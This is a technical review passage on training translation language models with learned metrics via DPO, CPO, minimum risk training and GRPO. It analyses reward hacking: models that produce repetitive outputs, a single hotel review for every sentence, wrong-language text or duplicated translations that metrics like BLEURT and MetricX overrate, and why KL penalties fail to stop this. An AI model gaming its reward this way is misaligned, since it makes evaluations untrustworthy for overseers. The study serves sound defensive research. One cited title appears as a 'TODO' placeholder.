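Chen and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual language model with 7 billion parameters, on BLEURT-ranked pairs. For Chinese to English, they first fine-tuned it on translations from earlier WMT test sets, then applied DPO to about 16,000 pairs and tested the result on WMT21. They translated the test set with beam search and estimated the KL divergence from 256 samples. They ran each setting once, with the same random seed.

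The length ratio in the table is the length of the output divided by the length of the human reference translation.

| Beta | KL (nats) | Length ratio | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | Not given | 17.6 | 77.9 | 61.6 |
| 0.1 | 174.1 | 3.01 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| 0.2 | 68.1 | 1.10 | 20.8 | 80.8 | 66.2 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 1.11 | 21.2 | 80.8 | 66.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.2 | 1.14 | 21.5 | 80.8 | 66.8 |
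| 1.2 | 32.0 | 1.09 | 22.4 | 81.3 | 67.1 |
| 1.55 | 29.0 | 1.13 | 21.9 | 81.1 | 67.1 |

At a beta of 0.1, the model wrote long, repetitive translations that received the highest BLEURT score of any system in the experiment. A developer choosing beta by BLEURT would have picked the worst model. BLEU and COMET scores both fell well below their starting values, which revealed the failure. Chen and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues had already seen the same failure at small betas.

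Doubling beta from 0.1 to 0.2 brought the outputs back to nearly normal length and raised COMET by 10.6 points. Increasing it further, from 0.2 to 1.55, raised COMET by only 0.3 points. BLEURT also rose, by 0.9 points, although a stronger penalty should lower the optimized score somewhat. The models trained with smaller betas may have overfitted the training pairs.

A model could still rank translations accurately after its own outputs had collapsed. Chen and colleagues used each trained model's implicit scores to classify 3,980 new pairs with a clear BLEURT winner. The models trained at betas of 0.1 and 0.5 picked the winner 87.1% and 87.3% of the time, even though one of them produced outputs three times too long. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little or no relationship between ranking accuracy and summary quality for DPO. A low loss on held-out pairs is therefore poor evidence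 that a model writes well.

The best beta also depends on the task. When Chen and colleagues trained a summarizer with DPO, they used a preference model to compare its summaries with human-written ones. The summarizer's win rate was highest, at 71.5%, with a beta of 0.07, where the divergence was 57 nats. It fell to 57.8% with a beta of 0.7. In Chinese-to-English translation, COMET and BLEU were highest with a beta of 1.2.

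The size of the quality gap within each pair may explain part of this difference. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), work on a DPO variant called β-DPO found that pairs with a large gap need a larger beta to prevent overfitting. Pairing the best of 32 translations with the worst produces large gaps by design. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust beta for each pair. Their method estimates whether a slightly smaller beta would separate the winner from the loser more clearly, then lowers or raises beta accordingly. It beat ordinary DPO on chatbot benchmarks, but they did not test it on translation.

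### Does a high KL divergence reveal overoptimization?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a large KL divergence is a good indicator of overoptimization, which they call reward hacking. The Chinese-English results seem to support this, because the one collapsed model had by far the highest divergence.

Part of that divergence comes from length, however, because an output three times as long will usually have a larger total. Dividing the divergence by the length ratio gives 58 at a beta of 0.1 and 62 at 0.2, so relative to length, the collapsed model had moved no further from the starting model than one that translated well. The comparison is rough because the KL estimate came from samples and the length ratio from beam search.

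The French-English experiment is a harder test. Chen and colleagues had only about 800 pairs, and they used BLOOMZ-mt-7b without further fine-tuning because fine-tuning made it repeat itself. DPO-RK in the table is a modified version of DPO that also trains on tied pairs.

| System | Beta | KL (nats) | Length ratio | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0 | Not given | 17.6 | 85.4 | 74.8 |
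| DPO | 0.1 | 53.6 | 1.40 | 25.8 | 82.3 | 74.7 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 30.8 | 1.60 | 23.7 | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 16.7 | 1.00 | 36.8 | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 11.8 | 0.98 | 38.8 | 86.5 | 76.5 |
| DPO-RK | 0.3 | 15.5 | 1.10 | 36.1 | 86.1 | 76.5 |
| DPO-RK | 0.9 | 11.6 | 1.40 | 27.2 | 85.3 | 76.4 |
| DPO-RK | 1.2 | 11.8 | 1.57 | 24.4 | 84.8 | 76.3 |

The starting BLEU score is the same as in the Chinese-English table, possibly because of a copying error, so COMET is the safer baseline here.

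At a beta of 1.2, DPO and DPO-RK had the same KL divergence, 11.8 nats. DPO's translations were the right length and scored 1.1 points above the starting model on COMET, while DPO-RK's were 57% too long and scored 0.6 points below the starting model. Their scores on BLEURT, the optimized metric, differed by only 0.2 points.

Eight of the 29 French-English systems ended with a lower COMET score than the starting model. A KL threshold of 30 nats, the level Chen and colleagues mention, would flag five of those eight, plus one system whose score did not fall. The three it would miss are DPO-RK models with divergences below 12 nats. In the Chinese-English experiment, the same threshold would flag 16 systems, but 15 of them scored above the starting model on COMET.

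The length ratio does much better. The eight weaker French-English systems and the one Chinese-English system that collapsed all had ratios of at least 1.40, while no other system exceeded 1.30. But like the length rule in the repaired version of RAFT, this check detects only failures that involve length.

An average KL divergence can also hide a few terrible outputs. If 2% of translations are 30 times the normal length, the overall length ratio is 1.58, but a set of 256 samples would include only about five of them. Decoding may matter too, because beam search can get stuck in repetitive loops that random sampling escapes. The divergence would then be measured on different text from the translations that BLEU and COMET scored. Repetition also adds little to the divergence if the starting model was already prone to it, which is plausible for this version of BLOOMZ.

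*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt any fixed KL threshold. In earlier experiments, true quality at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. The paper argues that the turning point depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. DPO has no separate reward model, but the number of training pairs may have a similar effect. That would fit the results from Chen and colleagues, where a model trained on 16,000 pairs did well at 68 nats and one trained on 800 pairs did badly at 31. The languages and starting models also differed, so the number of pairs is only one possible cause.

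The two experiments also show that beta only loosely determines the divergence. With the same beta of 1.2 and the same learning rate, DPO reached 32.0 nats in Chinese-English and 11.8 in French-English. Training length probably contributed to the difference. At a batch size of 4, one pass through 16,000 pairs takes 4,000 updates, while one pass through 800 pairs takes 200, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150 updates.

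### Tied pairs as regularization

Most developers discard pairs with similar scores. Chen and colleagues kept them, pairing the two different translations of each sentence with the closest BLEURT scores. If people would prefer each translation half the time (γ = 0.5), the ideal odds between the two are the same as the starting model's at every beta, so training on a tied pair teaches the model to keep those odds.

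Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so Chen and colleagues marked the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score as the winner. These labels contain little consistent information, and the margins on tied pairs barely grew during training. For Chinese-English translation with a beta of 0.7, adding the ties cut the KL divergence from 44.1 to 13.3 nats.

The regularization lowered the best COMET score from 81.3 to 80.6 and the best BLEURT score from 67.1 to 66.6, excluding the collapsed model, whose BLEURT score of 67.7 was misleading. Staying closer to the starting model does not fully explain the drop, because DPO with ties scored 80.1 on COMET at a divergence of 36 nats, while ordinary DPO scored 81.3 at 32 nats. In French-English, where beta could be large without ties, adding them barely changed the best scores.

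DPO-RK treats ties as a separate outcome, using the Rao–Kupper model, in which a judge cannot detect differences below a certain threshold. The probability of a win is σ(β m − ln 3). The probability of a tie is highest, at 50%, when m is 0, so training on a tied pair pushes m toward zero. A second variant, DPO-D, does the same with a slightly different formula.

In Chinese-English translation, DPO-RK with a beta of 0.5 scored 81.0 on COMET and 67.1 on BLEURT. Its divergence was 11.7 nats, about a third of ordinary DPO's at similar scores. Even at a beta of 0.1, its length ratio was 1.22, compared with 3.01 for ordinary DPO.

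In Chen and colleagues' French-English results, DPO-RK's length ratio increased from 1.10 to 1.57 and BLEU fell from 36.1 to 24.4 as beta rose from 0.3 to 1.2. This contradicts their claim that larger betas or tie-aware training can fix reward hacking without making translations worse. They don't explain the result. The loss may have held the ratios within each pair in place while probability moved to longer outputs that were in none of the pairs.

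Each setting was run only once, so chance could also explain some of the pattern. DPO-D produced length ratios of 1.07, 4.35 and 1.06 at betas of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and it is hard to see why 0.5 would be so much worse than the values on either side. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether these failures come from the method or from unstable training.

Which pairs count as ties also depends on the metric. If BLEURT gives a correct translation and a fluent mistranslation the same score, training preserves the starting model's preference between them, whether or not it was right. In a later Chinese-English experiment, Chen and colleagues instead defined ties as pairs that different metrics ranked in opposite orders, so the model learned to favor a translation only when the metrics agreed. They tried five betas from 0.1 to 0.9 for each method, and the best tie-aware models beat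 the best DPO model on every metric. They reported only the best result for each method, so the experiment does not show how quality changed with beta. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) independently developed another version of DPO with ties in *TODO*, for general language-model training.

### Other recent translation studies

Other recent studies of metric-ranked training give less information about beta. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a language model to reword source sentences so that a separate system translates them better. It generates 16 rewrites per sentence, ranks them by the xCOMET score of the resulting translation, and trains with DPO at a fixed beta of 0.1. With Gemma3 as the translator, DPO scored 49.4 on xCOMET, compared with 48.4 for ordinary fine-tuning on good rewrites. DPO also did better on MetricX, which was not used in the ranking, but fine-tuning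 did slightly better on GEMBA. With Qwen3, DPO did better on all three metrics.

That study used the same beta that caused the collapse in Chinese-English, and its reported averages show no similar failure. But it trained on rewrites instead of translations, with a batch size of 256 and at most three passes through the data.

CRPO selects training pairs by combining a reward from the COMET family with the model's own confidence in each translation, so the model's probabilities affect the choice of data as well as the loss. It outperformed the other methods tested when results were averaged over ten translation directions. It also came first under BLEURT, which its developers used to address the concern that the reward and the evaluation metric were too closely related.

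The order of the pairs can matter too. *CLewR* (2026) reports that a training schedule with repeated restarts improved both BLEU and COMET across several language models and preference methods. The methods included CPO, which adds a likelihood loss on the winning translation.

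## Adding the ordinary translation loss to metric training

A developer can also keep likelihood in the objective by training on good translations and on the metric at the same time. For a source sentence x with a given translation t, the ordinary translation loss is −log π(t | x), the loss that taught the model to translate in the first place. With m now standing for the share of the metric loss, the mixed loss is

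L = m × L_metric + (1 − m) × L_likelihood

The ordinary translation loss pulls the model toward particular texts, while a KL penalty pulls it toward the starting model's whole output distribution.

### What each term punishes

Suppose the starting model gives a probability of 0.10 to a sentence's human translation, 0.899 to all other good translations combined, and 0.001 to a stock sentence unrelated to the source. The table shows three ways training could change these probabilities.

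| Model | Human translation | Other good ones | Stock sentence | KL (nats) | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Drops the human translation | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 6.91 |
| Writes the stock sentence half the time | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.78 | 2.30 |
| Writes only the human translation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

The KL penalty barely rises when the model stops producing the human translation, but rises sharply when it produces the stock sentence. The likelihood loss does the opposite. The last model has the best possible likelihood loss, but its KL penalty is nearly as high as that of the model that writes the stock sentence half the time.

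The third row makes the likelihood loss look useless against stock sentences, but it assumes that the stock sentence takes probability only from the other translations. If it takes the same fraction from all of them, a stock sentence with probability s raises the likelihood loss by −ln(1 − s). Suppose it also scores 0.10 higher on the metric than the average translation. The mixed loss then changes by

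−0.10 m s − (1 − m) ln(1 − s)

For any m below 1/1.1, or about 0.91, this is positive for every s, so using the stock sentence always raises the loss. At m = 0.95 the loss is lowest at s = 0.47, and with no likelihood term it is lowest at s = 1. The result doesn't depend on how probable the stock sentence was initially, whereas the protection from a KL penalty does.

The threshold depends on how the software scales the two losses. If it averages the likelihood loss over the 30 tokens of a sentence and leaves the metric loss unchanged, the threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.25. So a value of m, like a value of beta, doesn't transfer directly from one paper to another.

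### Minimum risk training

The best evidence on the mixed loss comes from minimum risk training. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method to neural translation models. Risk is the average loss of the model's translations, weighted by their probabilities, and the loss is usually the negative of a metric score. In the paper's example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. Training needs only the scores, so the metric can be any program that outputs a number.

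In practice, the method generates a set of candidates for each sentence and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

Q(y) = π(y)^α / Σ π(y′)^α

The sum covers only the candidates, and α controls how sharply Q favors the probable ones. Training then minimizes the average loss under Q. Shen and colleagues found that 100 samples per sentence were enough.

The rescaling creates the same weakness as in DPO. Candidates with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 have the same Q as candidates that are each a thousand times less probable, so the risk can fall while all of them become rare. Edunov, Ott and colleagues saw this in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) when they added the human translation (the reference) to the candidates, as Shen and colleagues had done. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything and a slightly higher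 one to the reference, so they left the reference out of the candidate set. Generating new candidates at every step also helps, because an output that gains the lost probability will soon appear among them and be scored.

Minimum risk training is still in use outside translation. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) applies it to writing reports.

### One hotel review for every source sentence

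In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to look for flaws in metrics. They first trained ordinary translation models in six directions, then continued training each one on a single metric, using beam search to generate 12 candidates per sentence. For each metric, they kept the checkpoint that scored highest on it. The table shows the results of training on BLEURT. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

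| Direction | Steps to peak | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

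For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the English-to-German model produced the same two-sentence hotel review in German instead of a translation. The review praises the location and the helpful staff, but the word for "helpful" is garbled. Another 386 outputs differed from it only in the capitalization of one letter. Together the two versions made up 36% of the output.

The review's BLEURT score was 0.87 when the human translation was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any human translation.

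A universal translation can come to dominate the output only if the translation model can easily produce it and the metric rewards it. The first condition held here because the German-English training data contained many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, so the model had learned these phrases well and could produce them for any source text.

BLEURT's high score for the German sentence is harder to explain. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT absorbed the same imbalance because its training data came from translation corpora and its developers added a lot of synthetic text, but they did not test this by retraining BLEURT on more balanced data. The English-to-Chinese model also collapsed, even though its training data came from a different collection, so hotel reviews explain the form of the German sentence better than they explain the weakness in BLEURT.

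BARTScore, another metric in the study, failed in a different way. It scores a translation by the probability that a separate language model gives it. A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore produced the same long string of "Mallorca!" for 141 test sentences. Yan and colleagues think such a metric favors whatever is easy to generate. High probability under some language model is therefore a poor safeguard by itself. The likelihood loss differs because it raises the probability of a fixed text, a human translation of the source sentence.

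### Mixing in the likelihood loss

Yan and colleagues then trained English-to-German models on BLEURT with the mixed loss. As the share of the likelihood loss grew, the fall in the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came at m = 0.4 and m = 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore (a metric that matches words by meaning) held steady while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose.

The idea is older than learned metrics. Edunov and colleagues credit the weighted mixture to Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. Edunov and colleagues' best mixture for German to English, with BLEU as the metric, gave the ordinary loss a share of 0.3 and scored 32.85 BLEU, compared with 32.45 for minimum risk training alone.

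Yan and colleagues did not have people rate the translations, so the case for 0.4 or 0.6 rests on automatic metrics in one language direction. The comparison also somewhat favors the mixed loss. BLEU and BERTScore reward agreement with a human translation, and the likelihood loss trains the model to imitate human translations, so it should keep those two scores up even if readers notice no difference.

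Early stopping was a serious alternative to the mixed loss. Before it collapsed, the model trained on BLEURT alone had gained more in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the mixed-loss model ever did, though its BLEU and BERTScore had already dropped. A developer who trusts the learned metrics could reasonably prefer a checkpoint from before the collapse, but the mixed loss is safer for someone who can't watch the run closely.

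Adding a second metric also prevented the collapse. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% without the likelihood loss, and the model again wrote a different translation for each sentence. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell quickly under a COMET-type reward alone, and that adding BLEU to the reward, as in MT-R1-Zero, prevented this. A BLEU reward ties the model to the human translation less strictly than the likelihood loss does, because it gives partial credit to any output that shares phrases with that translation, while the likelihood loss counts only the exact tokens.

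### Contrastive preference optimization

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) brings the likelihood loss into preference training. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, start from the DPO loss and replace the starting model with one that gives every output the same probability. The starting model's two terms then cancel out, which leaves a comparison between the winner and the loser under the trained model alone. To this they add the likelihood loss on the winner:

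L_CPO = −log σ( β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l) ) − log π(y_w)

DPO has to run two models on every pair, so CPO needs about half the memory and half the computation in the forward pass.

Xu and colleagues use a theorem to justify dropping the starting model from the DPO loss. If the starting model always produced the preferred translation, the simplified loss would be an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. But training doesn't start from a model like that, and because it would give the rejected translation a probability of 0, the constant would be infinite. The experiments are therefore a better reason to use CPO than the theorem.

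The likelihood loss fixes a problem that adjusting beta can't. In the earlier example of two models with identical DPO losses, the likelihood loss is 0.92 for the good model and 3.51 for the one that mostly wrote a repetitive output, so training with CPO would clearly favor the good one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the general argument for chat models in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They point out that beta changes only the size of the DPO gradient on each pair, whereas a likelihood loss also changes its direction. They prove that combining the two losses limits overoptimization if the training data cover the kinds of answers a good model would give.

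Xu and colleagues tested CPO on ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For each of about 20,000 source sentences in ten translation directions, they used the human translation, GPT-4's and ALMA's own. Two QE models, KIWI-XXL (a large version of COMETKiwi) and xCOMET, scored all three, and the highest-scoring translation became the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. The table gives average scores from the same two QE models. Beta was 0.1 throughout.

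| Training loss | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, xCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Likelihood of the winner only | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

DPO alone made the model slightly worse, but adding the likelihood loss made it better than the starting model on every score. Removing the starting model from the loss then made almost no difference to translation into English and slightly improved translation from English. A separate ablation of CPO found that dropping either the preference term or the likelihood term lowered the scores.

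Xu and colleagues used DPO only at the default beta of 0.1. Their table shows that the likelihood loss rescues DPO at this small beta, but a larger beta might have done the same, since DPO did better at a larger beta in Chen and colleagues' Chinese-English experiment.

They also fixed the weight of the likelihood loss at 1, which is large relative to the preference term. That term can push up the winner's log-probability with a strength of at most beta, or 0.1, while the likelihood loss, as printed, pushes with a strength of 1. Nearly all the upward pressure on the winner therefore comes from the likelihood loss, and the preference term mostly pushes the loser down. Averaging the likelihood loss over tokens would also change this balance.

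The QE models that chose the pairs also produced the scores in the table, but there is other evidence that CPO improved the translations. BLEURT rose from 75.0 to 76.0 for translation from English and from 74.0 to 74.8 for translation into English. Four bilingual raters scored 400 Chinese-to-English sentences on a scale of 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. BLEU fell by 2.2 points in that direction, so a drop in BLEU doesn't have to mean worse translations. BLEU fell further for translation from English, from 31.9 to 27.0 on average, but nobody rated those translations.

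CPO's likelihood loss is a weaker safeguard than the one Yan and colleagues used, because the metric also selects the target text for that loss. If the metric scores a stock sentence highest, both terms of CPO's loss raise that sentence's probability. RAFT, which trains only on the likelihood of the outputs the metric scores highest, collapsed in this way. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing among three translations from strong sources, any of which would have been an acceptable target.

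### Systems from 2025 and 2026

In *M²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a translation system at Alibaba on the CPO loss, including its likelihood term. For each sentence, they paired the best of eight candidate translations with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, and used all four pairs. They also compared standard preference losses on the same 9-billion-parameter model. Gemini scored coverage, an estimate of how much of the source's meaning survives in the translation.

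| Loss | Likelihood term | Starting model in the loss | Coverage | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| DPO | No | Yes | 96.91 | 88.48 |
| SimPO | No | No | 97.06 | 88.74 |
| ORPO | Yes | No | 96.47 | 87.86 |
| CPO | Yes | No | 97.13 | 88.59 |

CPO had the best coverage, and SimPO, which has neither a likelihood term nor a KL penalty, had the best xCOMET score. ORPO came last even though it has a likelihood term. The gap between CPO and SimPO is probably noise, since Wang and colleagues report another setting twice, and its two sets of scores differ by 0.08 and 0.20. The likelihood term seems to matter much less on a strong model with carefully filtered pairs than it did for ALMA.

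In the M²PO experiments, Wang and colleagues keep the weight of the likelihood term at 1. They rank candidates by a mixture of the quality score and the trained model's log-probability per token, and they vary the proportions. Ranking by quality alone gave 96.98 for coverage and 89.44 on xCOMET. An equal mixture gave 97.01 and 89.08, and log-probability alone gave 96.67 and 88.32. The best result, 97.87 and 89.67, came from raising the share of log-probability from 0.1 to 0.9 during training. Raising it to 1 instead reduced coverage to 97.62, which they attribute to the model reinforcing its own hallucinations.

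For Alibaba's WMT 2026 entry, described in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted M²PO so that the model generates new candidates at every step and another language model scores them. They also dropped the likelihood term and returned to comparing each pair with the frozen starting model, as DPO does, with a beta of 0.1. They don't explain the switch or compare the two versions. One plausible reason is that the winner is now always the model's own sample, so a likelihood term would amount to adding RAFT to the loss.

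### When to prefer the likelihood loss

The likelihood loss is most useful when the developer has target texts that are better than the model's current output. A KL penalty penalizes every move away from the starting model, including moves toward a better translation. This is a serious drawback for a language pair where the starting model is poor, and even a few thousand good human translations may be a better anchor than that model.

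The target translations need checking before training, because the model will learn their mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's output higher than the human translation for 73% of sentences translated into English, though quality estimation models can misjudge such comparisons. Using the best of several independent translations as the target, as CPO does, is a reasonable compromise if a person checks a sample of the selected translations.

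Adding the translation loss also takes less memory than a KL penalty because there is no second model to store. The saving is smaller for developers who train only low-rank adapters, since they can keep one copy of the large model and switch adapters to recover the starting model's probabilities. The KL penalty still requires extra computation in that case.

A KL penalty is the better choice when only source sentences are available, or when the developer wants to preserve the variety of the model's translations, for example for MBR decoding. It also suits models whose existing behavior should be preserved on inputs that the target texts don't cover. A developer can combine the KL penalty with the translation loss, as in the DPO-plus-likelihood row of Xu and colleagues' table, but in that experiment keeping the starting model loaded doubled memory use without improving on CPO.

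## Bad outputs that a likelihood or KL term lets through

A KL penalty doesn't completely rule out any output. The penalty for a bad output depends on how improbable it was under the starting model, and training still favors the output if the metric overrates it by more than the penalty. The log-probability term in reranking works the same way. Errors that the starting model already makes fairly often therefore incur only a small penalty, and a beta large enough to keep out bizarre text may do almost nothing to prevent them.

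### The price of an exploit

An exploit is a habit that raises the metric's score without improving the translation, such as adding a stock phrase or writing in the wrong language. Suppose a share q of the starting model's outputs already have this habit, and they score Δ higher than the rest. By the shared formula, the odds of the exploit in the ideal trained model are

q / (1 − q) × exp(Δ/β)

The exploit appears in half of all outputs when Δ equals β ln[(1 − q)/q], which is close to β ln(1/q) when q is small. A model that always uses the exploit and otherwise writes as before has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so its KL penalty is β ln(1/q).

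Suppose a three-token suffix raises the score of any translation, and the starting model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.05. The suffix then has a probability of 0.000125 and lowers the log-likelihood by 9 nats. At a beta of 0.01, the penalty is 0.09 points of reward. That is large on COMET's scale of roughly 0 to 1, and slightly more than the repaired version of RAFT gained on the low-resource pairs. But MetricX scores run from −25 to 0 on the MQM scale, where 0.09 is less than a tenth of the penalty for a minor error. Giving MetricX the same protection as COMET would take a beta of about 0.25.

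This calculation assumes that training uses the raw score. With GRPO's normalization, the penalty for the same suffix is 0.09 standard deviations under either metric, which is only 0.003 points for the four COMET scores in the earlier GRPO example.

The KL penalty for a habit depends on the habit's total probability under the starting model, which can be much higher than that of any single output. A developer can estimate this probability before training by sampling a few thousand translations from the starting model and counting how many show the habit. A habit found in 1% of them adds 4.6 nats of KL, which is a penalty of 0.046 points at a beta of 0.01.

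Long outputs can also have a high likelihood. Suppose a model starts copying the source with probability 0.02 and then gives each of the next 29 tokens a probability of 0.98. The whole copy has a log-probability of −4.5 nats, while a good 30-token translation with an average token probability of 0.75 has −8.6. In reranking, the log-probability term would favor the copy.

The protection that the ordinary translation loss provides does not depend on q, but if the human translations contain omissions or untranslated passages, the model can learn to produce them by training on that loss.

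### Which bad outputs are cheap

The table sorts common bad outputs by how often a reasonably good starting model is likely to produce them. These frequencies are rough because they vary with the model and language pair.

| Output | Share in the starting model | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same stock sentence for many sources | Almost none | Counting duplicate outputs | Slightly different versions |
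| Long repetition | Low, except in weak models | Length ratio | A single short repeat |
| Copy or paraphrase of the source | Up to several percent | Language identification | Sentences made up mostly of names |
| Translation into a related language | Up to several percent | Language identification | Very similar languages, mixed text |
| Small addition | Often high | Word alignment | Words that resemble something in the source |
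| Small omission | Often high | Word alignment | One short but important word |
| Wrong number or name | Often high | None of these | Nearly all cases |

A KL penalty is most effective against stock sentences. At a beta of 0.01, a stock sentence that starts with a log-probability of −40 loses 0.40 points, which is prohibitive on a scale from 0 to 1. On MetricX, the same penalty is too small to prevent such sentences, because 0.40 points is less than half the deduction for a minor error. Counting duplicate outputs would have exposed the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded, especially if the count ignored capitalization.

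The start of a long repetition is usually improbable because a sound model tends to stop when the translation is complete. But each further repeat is more predictable than the last, so most of the penalty comes at the start. Checking the length ratio catches long repetitions whatever their probability.

Small additions are harder to catch. Li and colleagues saw invented content in translations from a run without a KL penalty, but output length in that run was not significantly abnormal, so a length check would probably have passed those translations.

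Wrong numbers and names are the hardest errors to catch. Changing "15 people" to "50 people" leaves the language, length and number of words the same, and a word aligner will probably still match the wrong number with the one in the source because they play the same role. A program can compare the digits in the source and the translation, but it needs rules for numbers written as words and for languages that group digits differently.

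Some shortcuts are specific to the task. In PEGRL, the model also edits its own drafts, and it can return a draft unchanged. Shen and colleagues give an unchanged draft a reward of zero if its estimated quality is below 0.95.

### A collapse with the KL penalty switched on

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, give the clearest example in translation of an exploit that a KL penalty failed to stop. To improve translation for languages with little translated text, they trained on source sentences alone, using MetricX as a quality estimation (QE) reward. Their main model was LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, which covers more than 100 languages. They trained it using GRPO with eight samples per sentence and a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.01.

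Their finished method, WALAR, adds a language check and a word-alignment score to the reward. For comparison, they also trained LLaMAX on the QE score alone. Every version in this comparison used the same settings, so the QE-only run also had the KL penalty, with a beta of 0.01.

The QE-only model's share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43% on the FLORES-101 test set. Its score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU designed for many languages, fell from 15.73 to 1.47 for translation out of seven representative languages and from 18.81 to 3.27 for translation into them.

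The price calculation helps explain why the penalty was so ineffective. Moving from 7.67% to 92.43% can take as little as

0.9243 × ln(0.9243/0.0767) + 0.0757 × ln(0.0757/0.9233) = 2.1 nats

At a beta of 0.01, this gives a penalty of 0.021 MetricX points, or 0.021 standard deviations after GRPO's normalization. The true divergence was surely higher, partly because some language pairs started with far fewer errors. Only 0.3% of LLaMAX's translations into English were in the wrong language, but even there, always using the wrong language would add only 5.8 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.058 points.

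The exploit was also easy to find. If 7.67% of samples are in the wrong language, 47% of groups of eight contain at least one, so GRPO can start rewarding wrong-language output immediately. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a billion might never appear in training.

The form of the penalty weakened it further. The loss given by Liu and colleagues uses the k3 estimate of KL, which limits the downward push on any output to beta, or 0.01. An output that scores one standard deviation above its group's mean gets an upward push of 1. The NLLB models that collapsed in Tibetan were also trained with a KL penalty, with a smaller beta of 0.001.

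In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a beta of 0.01 was far too small for this reward. They did not try a larger beta or train without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the KL term helped or whether a stronger one would have worked.

### What the collapsed models wrote

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues describe QE-trained models that copy the source sentence, and they say a QE model gives the copy a perfect score. They don't report how often this happened. A language detector would count a copy as the wrong language, so copies may make up part of the 92.43%.

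Output length suggests that the collapsed model did more than copy the source sentences. Its outputs averaged only 40 tokens, while the reference translations averaged 62. Source sentences should have about the same average length as the references, because the test's 1,414 translation directions pair the seven languages with the others in both directions. The model also did not simply switch to English, because its scores for translation into English would then not have collapsed. Its average xCOMET score for translation into the seven languages, which include English, was 0.13 out of 100, with wrong-language outputs counted as zero.

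In several examples, MetricX penalizes these errors only slightly. For one French sentence that should have been translated into German, it gave −0.29 to a German version with added content, −0.35 to an Italian translation and −0.37 to a French paraphrase. All three scores are close to perfect. Liu and colleagues give no score for a correct translation, so the example does not show that MetricX scores the errors higher.

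In an English-to-Chinese example, an English paraphrase of the source scored −0.66, while a Chinese translation with invented details scored −3.70. On the raw scale with a beta of 0.01, the paraphrase's 3.04-point lead would offset 304 nats of KL divergence. A KL penalty that weak cannot keep the model from paraphrasing the source in English, however rarely it did so before training.

In a preliminary run, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to exploit MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference translation, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. They do not give the beta for this run. The larger models never learned to do this, possibly because they were less likely to repeat a translation in the first place.

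### Adding checks to the reward

WALAR's language check uses GlotLID, a detector that covers more than 1,600 languages. An output in the wrong language gets a reward of −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Any other output gets

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

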